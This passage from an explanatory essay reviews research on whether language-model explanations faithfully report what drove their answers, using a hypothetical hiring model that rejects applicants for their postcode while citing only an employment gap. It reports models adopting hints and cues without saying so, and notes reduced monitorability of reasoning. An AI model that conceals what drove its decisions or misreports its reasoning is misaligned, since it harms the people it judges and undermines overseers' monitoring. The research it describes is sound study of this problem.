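Sycophancy has the highest disclosure rate by one method and the second lowest by the other. This is likely because a model can mention the professor's view, discuss the science, and then agree with the professor for what look like independent reasons. A reader learns that the hint was there, but not that it determined the answer.

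Accidental switches probably distort the comparison between hints as well. Each type of hint had 5,976 runs, and models switched to the hinted answer in 11% of runs with the consistency hint and 54% with the unethical hint. If 3% of runs switched by chance, they would make up more than a quarter of the switches with the consistency hint but about 6% of those with the unethical hint. Weak hints would then have lower disclosure rates even if models disclosed real influences equally often for every hint.

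These figures are for the chain of thought, which the applicant may never see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 switches by where keywords related to the hint appeared. In 55.4% of cases they appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The omission need not be deliberate, because the answer to an exam question can be a single line. But if a firm sends applicants only the model's final explanation, they get the part that discloses less.

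Asking the model afterwards may not help either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that text planted in models' reasoning reliably changed their answers, yet the models rarely acknowledged it when asked, even when the text was blatantly out of place.

A screening model gets most of its information from documents, where nobody points to an answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) came closest to studying this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with cues to the user's own leanings. The cue was either in the user's message or in content that a software tool had fetched. It was also either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from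 which the model had to infer them.

The researchers required more than a mention. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user. They calculated how often a model followed a cue without recording this:

Unverbalised adoption = *P*(answer follows the cue) × (1 − *P*(reasoning records the decision, given that the answer follows the cue))

If half of all answers follow the cue, and the reasoning records the decision to follow it in 40% of those cases, then 30% of all answers follow the cue with no record of that decision in the reasoning (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30).

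All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer it. Unverbalised adoption was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unverbalised adoption rose for cues in the user's message.

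An answer can agree with a cue without resulting from it. The cues favoured each side equally often, so a model that always took the same side would agree with half of them. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue. But if the fetched material had less effect on the answers, some explanations would be counted as omitting an influence that did not exist. With that reservation, the results suggest that a postcode is especially easy to omit, since it sits in a raw document and nobody has stated what it implies.

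Outsiders cannot run these tests fully on the leading closed models because the developers do not publish the complete reasoning text. OpenAI publishes a related measure, monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from what the model writes. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report of a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. This decrease gives no reason to expect a high disclosure rate, though monitorability is a different measure.

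The test also gets harder to run as models get better at resisting hints, because there are fewer switched answers to score. In its tests of this type, OpenAI does not report a result if the added factor affected fewer than 10% of the problems.

### When an omission is only incompleteness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue against calling these omissions unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer, they argue, so an explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false.

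One study ran the hint test on three small models, using a professor's opinion, metadata, or black squares marking an option as the hint. An explanation failed if the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The test labelled at least 80% of these switches unfaithful for every model, hint and set of questions. The researchers then ran two other tests on the explanations that had failed, replacing the reasoning with dots and erasing its steps from the model's weights. With Llama-3.2-3B, the dots changed up to 60% of the answers, and erasing a step changed at least half of the answers that the method could assess. So the reasoning often helped to produce the hinted answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

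This is less of a conflict than it seems, since reasoning can help produce an answer and still leave out what prompted it, like the stern paragraph about the applicant's gap. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of reporting. They rightly argue that failing to mention the hint does not by itself prove an explanation unfaithful.

They also offer a way to tell the two failings apart. If a model omits the hint only because it has to select, some of its other attempts at the same question should include it. Suppose that *n* attempts switch to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint. The chance that a random selection of *k* attempts contains at least one mention is

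faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 2 of 20 attempts mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@8 is 0.65.

Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 attempts per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, faithful@16 came close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. When the hint was metadata or black squares, more attempts made almost no difference for any of the three. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved on all three hints, but least on metadata and black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that explanations omitting the professor's opinion are often just incomplete, while those omitting the metadata or black squares are closer to unfaithful. They reason that if models were only occasionally faithful, more attempts should have helped with every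 hint.

But faithful@*k* rises with *k* whenever a model mentions a hint in some attempts but not all, and it rises faster when mentions are more common. If a model mentions one hint in 10% of attempts and another in 0.1%, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen independent attempts is about 81% for the first hint and 2% for the second. The two curves would look as different as the ones in the paper, even if the two omissions were of the same kind.

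Another difficulty is that only 36% of the explanations the judge model marked as mentioning the hint did so, according to the researchers' own labels. A score that needs only one success in sixteen attempts is very sensitive to such errors. The researchers repeated the dots and erasure tests on explanations that contained no words from the hint and got the same results, but that check does not cover faithful@*k*.

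A more direct approach is to test the reasons the explanation does give. Suppose a model switches to B after reading the professor's opinion and cites three facts about biology. The explanation is faithful but incomplete if the model would have given another answer without those facts, and unfaithful if it would have chosen B whatever the facts were. The hint test cannot distinguish these cases because it varies only the hint.

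Somebody also has to decide which omissions matter. An applicant has good reason to complain if the explanation leaves out the effect of her postcode, and less reason if it leaves out that the layout of her CV tipped a close decision. The grader's values may affect which factors she chooses to test, but not whether changing a factor flips the decision.

### Explanations that mention everything

An explanation has to do more than disclose the reasons for a decision. A copy of the whole application would include the postcode, the gap and every other reason that affected the decision, but the applicant couldn't tell from it which details mattered.

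Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, compare measures that do and do not have this loophole. The experiments insert one word into a question and run the model again. Let *M* be 1 if the new explanation mentions the word and 0 if not. Let *D* be 1 if the word changed the model's answer and 0 if not. Let *T* be the size of the change in the model's probabilities, which for a choice between two options is just the change in the probability of either one. Then:

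Counterfactual test = average of *M* over the cases where *D* = 1

Correlational counterfactual test = correlation between *M* and *T*

Phi version = correlation between *M* and *D*

The counterfactual test, from Atanasova and colleagues (2023), measures how often explanations mention the words that changed the answer. The correlational test, from Siegel and others, gives a high score only if explanations mention influential words more often than words that made little difference. The phi version of the correlational test measures nearly the same thing without needing the model's probabilities, which many companies don't release.

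Suppose that somebody makes 100 edits to job applications and 20 of them change the decision. These invented counts compare two styles of explanation:

| Explanation | Mentions among 20 edits that mattered | Mentions among 80 that did not | Disclosure rate | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 15 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Lists nearly everything | 19 | 76 | 0.95 | 0 |

A long list of factors gets a high disclosure rate, but the correlation shows that the list is uninformative. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes a similar correction for monitors. It multiplies the share of real cases that a monitor flags by the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

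Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of common-sense questions, with 20,000 insertions for each set. Across their settings, the phi version accounted for 92% of the variation in the full correlational score, while the plain disclosure rate accounted for 6%. Larger models scored higher within each family. Some differences in disclosure between models were due to length, because longer explanations mention more of both the words that matter and those that don't.

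Half of the models had no training in following instructions and imitated explanations that people had written. They often did about as well as their instruction-trained counterparts. Siegel and colleagues conclude that if people and models solve an easy problem in the same way, a model can name the right factor by writing what a person would write, without reporting on its own processing. A screening model that did this would name the gap, which people do cite, but would leave out the postcode because people would not cite it.

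The method also defines a mention crudely. It searches for the inserted word, so it misses synonyms and gives credit to an explanation that calls the word irrelevant.

### Supplying the fact that a model called missing

When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that something is missing, a researcher can add it and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with open-weight models, using possible answers to trivia questions as the candidates, each with a short profile.

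One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and explained that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile stating that the director died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. The added sentence came from another film's profile and was false of this one, but the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing. The new answer was wrong because the question was not about that film, so the reason seems to have affected the choice even though it was not a good one.

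A switch like this could also happen because any new sentence draws attention to an option. So Rastogi tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same profile, and put both sentences in the profile of an option the model had not mentioned. In this example, none of those edits changed the answer.

The table gives overall results for three models with four options per question, three other models with four options, and the first three models again with six. "25 v 7" means that the model chose the edited option only after the first edit in 25 cases and only after the second edit in 7.

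| Comparison | Four options | Four options, other models | Six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact v irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | 25 v 7* | 10 v 6 | 32 v 15 |
| Missing fact v irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned option | 17 v 6 | 13 v 4 | 22 v 5* |
| Missing fact at the rejected option v at an unmentioned one | 34 v 18 | 15 v 18 | 51 v 25* |
| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected option v at an unmentioned one | 19 v 9 | 11 v 9 | 36 v 9* |

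An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for running twelve tests.

The 25 v 7 result suggests that the stated reason had some influence. But the missing fact made a net difference beyond the irrelevant sentence in under 5% of the roughly 380 questions. The effect also weakened when Rastogi looked only at cases where the two inserted sentences read about equally naturally.

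In the most statistically secure result, 36 v 9, the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when it was in the profile of the rejected option. This result has nothing to do with the stated reason. The rejected option may have been the model's second choice, and so the easiest to move into first place. Without testing irrelevant sentences, a researcher might have attributed all of this movement to the stated reason.

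When the model doesn't switch, the result is also hard to interpret, because an option may still be worse than the model's first choice even after its profile is completed. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

About 32% of the specific complaints in the study were false, since the profile did contain what the model called missing. In 17% of the replies that Rastogi could check, an early version of the program that read them mistook the option a model had just rejected for its choice. That error would have produced six significant results instead of four.

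### Testing the gap and the postcode

The hiring firm can adapt this test. The counts below are invented. Suppose the model has rejected 200 applicants from poor districts, and each explanation names only an employment gap. The gaps are real, and the applicants meet every other requirement in the policy.

The firm first reruns every application unchanged, to check that the model repeats its decision. It then fills the gap with a job in one copy and adds an irrelevant line of the same length to another copy, in the same part of the CV:

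| | Invited after the irrelevant line | Rejected after the irrelevant line |
|---|---|---|
| Invited after the gap is filled | 2 | 138 |
| Rejected after the gap is filled | 4 | 56 |

In 138 cases, filling the gap led to an invitation but adding the irrelevant line did not, and in 4 cases the reverse happened. The gap clearly affected most of these decisions, and the effect did not come from lengthening the CV. It could still come partly from the added experience, since a job that fills the gap also adds 14 months of work. The firm could check this by shortening the gap to eleven months instead of filling it.

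Next, the firm restores the gap and changes only the postcode, to one in a wealthier district. Comparing this with the filled gap sorts the 200 rejections into four groups:

| Which edit led to an invitation? | Applications | The explanation that names only the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the gap, but not changing the postcode | 110 | Faithful, and complete as far as these two factors go |
| Either edit on its own | 30 | Faithful but incomplete |
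| Changing the postcode, but not filling the gap | 20 | Unfaithful |
| Neither edit on its own | 40 | Unclear |

Changing the postcode altered 50 decisions, and none of the 50 explanations mentions it, so a disclosure test would give a rate of 0%. Zaman and Srivastava's objection applies to only 30 of the 50 explanations, because in those cases the gap the model cited was also necessary for the rejection.

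For the 40 unclear cases, the firm should make both edits at once. Suppose 25 of these applicants then get an invitation. For them, the gap and the postcode were each enough to cause a rejection, so removing one left the other in place. Siegel and colleagues point out that tests which change one thing at a time miss such cases. The model still rejects the other 15 applicants after both edits, so something else on their applications is responsible. The firm can find it only by guessing what it is, perhaps the applicant's age or name, and running the applications again with that detail changed.

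## Whether the explanation predicts other decisions

Each rerun shows the hiring firm the effect of one edit to one application, and somebody has to think of the edit first. It would help more if a person could predict from the explanation how the model treats other applicants. Suppose the model cites the 14-month gap, and an observer predicts that it would invite an otherwise identical applicant with a five-month gap. If she is right, and would have guessed wrong without the explanation, she has learned something from it about how the model decides.

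Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the system's decisions on other inputs. The observer can be a person or another language model. In the test that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes, the observer *P* makes two predictions about a new input *x*′:

Without the explanation: *P*(*x*, *O*, *x*′)

With the explanation: *P*(*x*, *O*, *E*, *x*′)

Researchers show an observer an input and the model's decision on it, and ask the observer to predict the model's decision on a second input, once with the model's explanation and once without it. They then run the model on the second input and score both predictions. They need the prediction without the explanation because an observer can often guess correctly from the original decision alone. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had both people and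 language models make the two predictions.

The observer doesn't need to see the model's activations or agree with its reasons. The grader who thinks gaps are irrelevant can use "14-month employment gap" to predict rejections just as well as her successor can. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, call their version of the test "agnostic about what counts as good evidence". A model can defer to a supposed Stanford professor and still pass, as long as its reasoning lets a reader tell when the professor's opinion changed the answer.

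An observer who agrees with the model can still have an advantage when its explanation is vague. If the model writes "weak work history", she has to guess which histories it treats as weak, and she will guess better if she judges them the way the model does. The firm could check for this by comparing the accuracy of observers with opposite opinions about employment gaps.

### Predicting 18 models

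Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the test on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families:

1. A model reads a short description of a case, such as an employee's age, job, salary and years at the company. It predicts whether she will leave soon and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case that differs in one or two features.
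3. A second model predicts how the first will answer the new case, without the explanation and then with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers score both predictions.

The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects including heart disease, income and self-driving car crashes, and averaged the results over five predictor models. Except for the crashes, the cases came from existing datasets, because invented edits can produce unrealistic people, such as an executive in the lowest salary band.

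The score is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG), which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts the screening model's decisions on ten applications and gets six right. The explanations correct three of her four mistakes but mislead her about one application she had right, so she now gets eight right. The NSG is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. A score of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations made her predictions less accurate.

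| Model giving the explanations | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The explanations helped for all 18 models. The table lists the lowest score, the highest and three from leading developers, and it shows that bigger models do not reliably explain themselves better. No explanation could have reached 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. This randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%, while the explanations scored 35.6%.

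The predictors too often predicted that a small change in the case would change the answer, and some of the gain came from correcting this. Among pairs where the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B, one of the predictors, wrongly predicted a new answer in 38.8% without the explanation and 20.4% with it. An explanation could reduce these errors just by making the decision sound firm, without revealing what the decision depended on.

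The average also hides large differences between subjects. The NSG was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on the car-crash dilemmas, where the model had to choose who should die. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on those dilemmas. In one, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. A grader could find the stated principle reasonable and still predict the wrong decision from it.

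Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. That happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is slightly too strong, since the predictors may also have been wrong before they read the explanation.

For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also compared the explanation written for the user with the chain of thought. The explanation was more useful for predicting the models' other decisions, perhaps because it was shorter (an average of 135 words, compared with 722) and concentrated on the important features. A chain of thought can therefore disclose more influences, as in the hint tests, and still be less useful for prediction.

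### Explanations borrowed from other models

Perhaps any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors, whoever wrote it. To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used the three best models in each family:

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with borrowed explanations |
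|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than borrowed ones in every family, and each difference was statistically significant. But the borrowed explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, and the advantage of a model's own explanation was only about one percentage point in plain accuracy. The predictors apparently learned mostly why any model might give that answer.

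In one example from the remaining tenth, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. In the new case, she had more education and had been there longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when they read the model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

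Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own reasons, meaning knowledge that outsiders lack. But the borrowed explanations are a weak comparison, because each outsider was explaining its own decision and had never seen how the other model behaved. Someone who had worked beside a hiring manager for years would explain his decisions better than a stranger who happened to reject the same applicant.

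In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations with language models, then edited the prompts to see what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other. After the same training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

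These were small models answering yes-or-no questions, so the result does not rule out a slight advantage in the explanations of larger ones. Both findings could be true if a model has a little information about itself that a stranger lacks but could learn by observing it. Activations provide more direct evidence about privileged access.

### Asking for the smallest change

A rejected applicant may want a prediction of what she would have to change to get an interview. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can answer that sort of question. They built small datasets containing every combination of a few features. The income dataset, for instance, combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 imaginary people. The researchers ran a model on all of them to see exactly where its decision changed, then asked it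 to alter one person's details so that it would have decided the other way.

An answer can fail to flip the decision, or flip it with a needlessly large edit. The researchers measured the second fault by the excess distance:

Excess distance = *d*(original, model's edit) − *d*(original, smallest edit that works)

where *d* is a distance that equals 1 across the whole dataset. Suppose gaps range from 0 to 60 months and the screening model invites anyone whose gap is at most 12. For the applicant with a 14-month gap, the smallest edit that works removes two months. If the model answers "no gap at all", its edit removes 14, and the excess distance is 14/60 − 2/60 = 0.2. If it answers "13 months", the edit fails.

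All seven models had trouble finding small edits that flipped their decisions. When it wasn't told to keep the edit small, OpenAI's o3 flipped its decision every time, but its average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, models usually changed too little. On the income data, the average share of edits that flipped the decision fell from 97% to 36%. Across all datasets, models found the smallest successful edit 15% of the time.

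The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain their failures. In the 30 chains of thought that Mayne and colleagues read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own decision and wrote as if another model had made the original one. Telling it to predict its own behavior raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The latest models in the study date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

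This is compatible with the positive results for ordinary explanations. From "short time at the company", an observer can learn which feature matters and in which direction, which is often enough to predict the next case, but not how many years would change the answer. The hiring model could copy its twelve-month limit from the policy, but it has no document showing how much a postcode affects its decisions. An applicant who asks for the smallest change that would get her an interview should have the firm run the edited application before she relies on the answer.

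### Reports that change with the wording

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) proposes a test for reports on internal states, such as a model's statement that it was unsure about an application. A report passes if it stays the same when the wording around a task changes but the state of the task does not.

Four models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and rate their distress from 1 to 7 with each action. They could use a tool described as clearing "processing strain", but it only returned a reassuring message. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it. After they used a neutral tool that checked the system's status, their ratings fell by between 0 and 0.57 points, depending on the model.

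One weakness of the before-and-after comparison is that models may have used the tool when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway, since the description told them to use it when they noticed strain. Comparing whole sessions avoids this problem. Grok 4's average rating rose by 2.78 points over a session with the neutral tool, but by 1.26 with the soothing one. The other three models' ratings also rose less with the soothing tool, though the difference was slight for Gemini.

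Szeider notes that the reports may be false, or may accurately track an internal state that the wording changed, much as a sugar pill can really reduce pain. Either way, the ratings are poor evidence of how the task is going. A hiring firm could run a similar test by adding "confidence calibration complete" to its instructions. If the model then reports more confidence but makes each decision as often as before, an observer should not use its stated confidence to predict what it will do.

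### Good predictions from wrong reasons, and the reverse

An explanation can predict well while naming the wrong cause. Suppose the screening model rejects everybody from poor districts, but its explanation for rejecting one applicant cites only her employment gap. An observer reads this and predicts the decisions on 100 other applications, with these invented counts:

| | Poor district (all rejected) | Wealthy district (all invited) |
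|---|---|---|
| Gap over twelve months | 45 | 5 |
| No such gap | 5 | 45 |

If she predicts a rejection for everyone with a gap, she is right 90 times. If she would have been right 60 times without the explanation, the NSG is (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75, about twice the best score of the 18 models. But the gap had no effect on any of these decisions. Her ten mistakes include the five people without a gap who lose an interview because of where they live.

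*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses real records, which preserve the correlation between gaps and postcodes and so make this error harder to catch. A test that changes two features at once can also change the gap and the postcode together. The firm can separate them by editing applications until all four combinations of gap and postcode are equally common. The observer would then be right only half the time, and the explanation would no longer seem useful.

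A true explanation can also score badly because the reason rarely applies. Suppose the policy requires a bookkeeping certificate from an accredited college, and the model rejects an applicant because her college lost its accreditation. Its explanation gives that reason, so it is valid and faithful. But if only one applicant in a thousand has a certificate from a college that lost its accreditation, the explanation will hardly help anyone predict the other decisions. It would help much more with copies of her application that named a different college. The score therefore depends on which new cases the researcher chooses.

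An observer may also lack other information she needs to predict a model's decisions. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, she also has to know what the model thinks a bill weighs. If she gets that weight wrong, her mistake is not a flaw in the explanation.

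Explanations add little for a predictor that already knows how such models behave. Gemini 3 Flash predicted correctly 79.4% of the time without explanations and gained 4.8 percentage points from them. Qwen3-32B started at 65.0% and gained 11.9 points. Measured as a share of the possible improvement, the gains are about 23% and 34%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. An observer who had memorised the hiring policy and knew that the model followed it would gain nothing from even a perfectly accurate explanation.

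In some of their tests, Hase and Potts keep only new questions on which the predictor and the model disagree about the correct answer, so the predictor cannot succeed by assuming that the model shares its opinions. But these questions are unusual by design, so a score on them is weak evidence of how well the predictor would do on ordinary ones.

Reading an explanation can make a strong predictor less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the confident, specific claims in them were often wrong. A firm comparing two screening models should therefore use the same observers and the same set of applications for both.

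## Checking explanations against internal computation

Suppose the firm's reruns show that an applicant's postcode caused her rejection, but the model's explanation mentions only her employment gap. The reruns don't show how the model produced that explanation. It may have constructed a reason from the CV and the word "Rejected", without using any trace of the postcode in its activations. Or the postcode may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it, by making a stern sentence about the gap more likely. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that both accounts fit the same transcript, so reading more transcripts cannot distinguish them.

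The same doubt applies to correct explanations, since a model can name the gap simply because people usually do. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a self-report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and reserve "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded.

To settle whether an explanation matches a model's internal computation, someone has to alter the model's activations and see what changes. This requires access to the model's internals, so a firm that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to do it.

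### Changing an activation and watching both outputs

The basic tool is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one input, replaces some of its activations with the corresponding ones from a run on another input, and lets the model continue. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write the effect as

Effect = *d*( *M*(*x*), *M*(*x*; *h*(*x*) ← *h*(*x*′)) )

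where *M*(*x*) is the model's output on input *x*, *h* is the activation at a chosen layer and token, *x*′ is the other input, and *d* measures how much the two outputs differ. A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". If it writes "Italy" after receiving an activation from "Rome is the capital of", the answer depended on what that activation carried.

For the rejected applicant, the full check would go like this:

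1. Find where the model represents her postcode, by comparing its activations on applications that differ only in the postcode.
2. Patch in the activation from the version with a wealthy postcode while the model decides.
3. See whether a rejection becomes less likely.
4. Undo the patch, keep the word "Rejected" in the text, and make the same change while the model explains itself.
5. See whether the explanation changes.
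6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with controls, which are changes of the same size that carry no information about the postcode.

The first step proves little by itself. Researchers often use a probe for it, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. The applicant's postcode, for example, is almost certainly in the activations because the model has just read it. Step 4 keeps the decision fixed because, if the decision changed to an invitation, the explanation would naturally change too.

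| Does the decision change? | Does the explanation change? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The explanation depends on something that also drove the decision |
| Yes | No | The explanation did not depend on this copy of the information, but may have used another |
| No | Yes | The explanation depends on information that, at this place, did not drive the decision |
| No | No | Very little, because the researcher may have picked the wrong place |

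If a control has the same effect as the patch, the change is not specific to the postcode. Even a clean result in the first row does not show that the explanation is faithful, because the model could have been using the postcode, without mentioning it, while it wrote about the gap.

Patches can also mislead by putting the model into a state it would never reach on its own. A mixture of activations from two applications may produce strange output just because it is a mixture. Eftekharizadeh cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which a patch changed the output through a dormant pathway rather than through the part of the network that seemed responsible.

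### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's explanation of its method with the method it used. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

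To see what the model had done, they used a method that *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes in detail. Individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. For a single prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which each node is an active feature and each line shows how strongly one feature affects another.

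The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other computes only the last digit, with "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" leading to "the sum ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The model's account is right that it used 6 + 9, but the simplified graph contains no carrying and no separate sum of the tens. A grader checking for validity would still give the account full marks, since its steps are all correct and lead to 95.

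An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude until someone tests it on Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested the "6 + 9" feature, which was also active when Claude predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a task that involves adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced this feature with a "9 + 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. In another test, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but answered "Sacramento" when they replaced its features for Texas with those for California.

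These experiments are good evidence for the paths in the graph, but weaker evidence that the model did nothing else. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also include "error nodes" for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes, and they could contain a faint carrying step.

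The researchers traced how Claude produced the number 95 but not how it produced the sentence about carrying, so the graph does not test Anthropic's guess that Claude learned to write such sentences by imitating people.

In another case from the same paper, Claude's explanation matched its computation. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked Claude which one other symptom to ask about. Claude chose visual disturbances and explained that her condition suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't name the illness, but features for it were active before Claude answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a sign of gallbladder trouble, which it had also represented as a possibility. So the reason Claude gave had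 helped produce its answer. Steps 4 and 5 would be needed to find out whether the explanation drew on those features or inferred the illness afresh from the symptoms.

### Testing whether an explanation reuses the cause

Eftekharizadeh tried those later steps with a cause whose effect was already known. The prompt for each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions stated that a domain expert had concluded the answer was a particular option, which was always wrong. The model answered, then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because" in at most 48 tokens. The answer stayed fixed at the expert's option during the explanation.

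The expert's supposed opinion strongly affected the answers, but the explanations hardly ever mentioned it. The explanations were limited to 48 tokens, so any later mention would have been cut off. To find out whether the opinion affected the explanations anyway, Eftekharizadeh collected three kinds of internal evidence, each with its own control.

One approach was to look for the few components of the network that carried most of the opinion's effect on the explanation. On one set of questions, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of randomly chosen components of the same type. On a separate set, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the study's minimum of 2.0.

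Another test was to copy activations from the decision into the explanation. This moved the probabilities of the explanation's first word by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting foreign activations, whatever they contained, so it is little evidence of a link between the decision and the explanation.

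The third was to find a direction in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named, and erase it:

*h* ← *h* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩*v*

*v* is the direction, and the formula removes the part of the activation *h* that lies along it. In a variant, Eftekharizadeh replaced that part with the corresponding part from a run in which the expert named another option. An effect of 1 would mean the edit moved the probabilities for the explanation's first word as far as actually changing the expert's opinion does.

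With Llama-3.2-3B, the direction predicted the expert's option very accurately, with an *R*² of 0.955 where 1 is perfect. Erasing it had an effect of 0.0028. That is small but statistically clear, and it exceeded the effect of erasing a random direction of a similar kind. Most studies would probably have stopped there. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had named. Erasing this meaningless direction produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. The rule, fixed in advance, was

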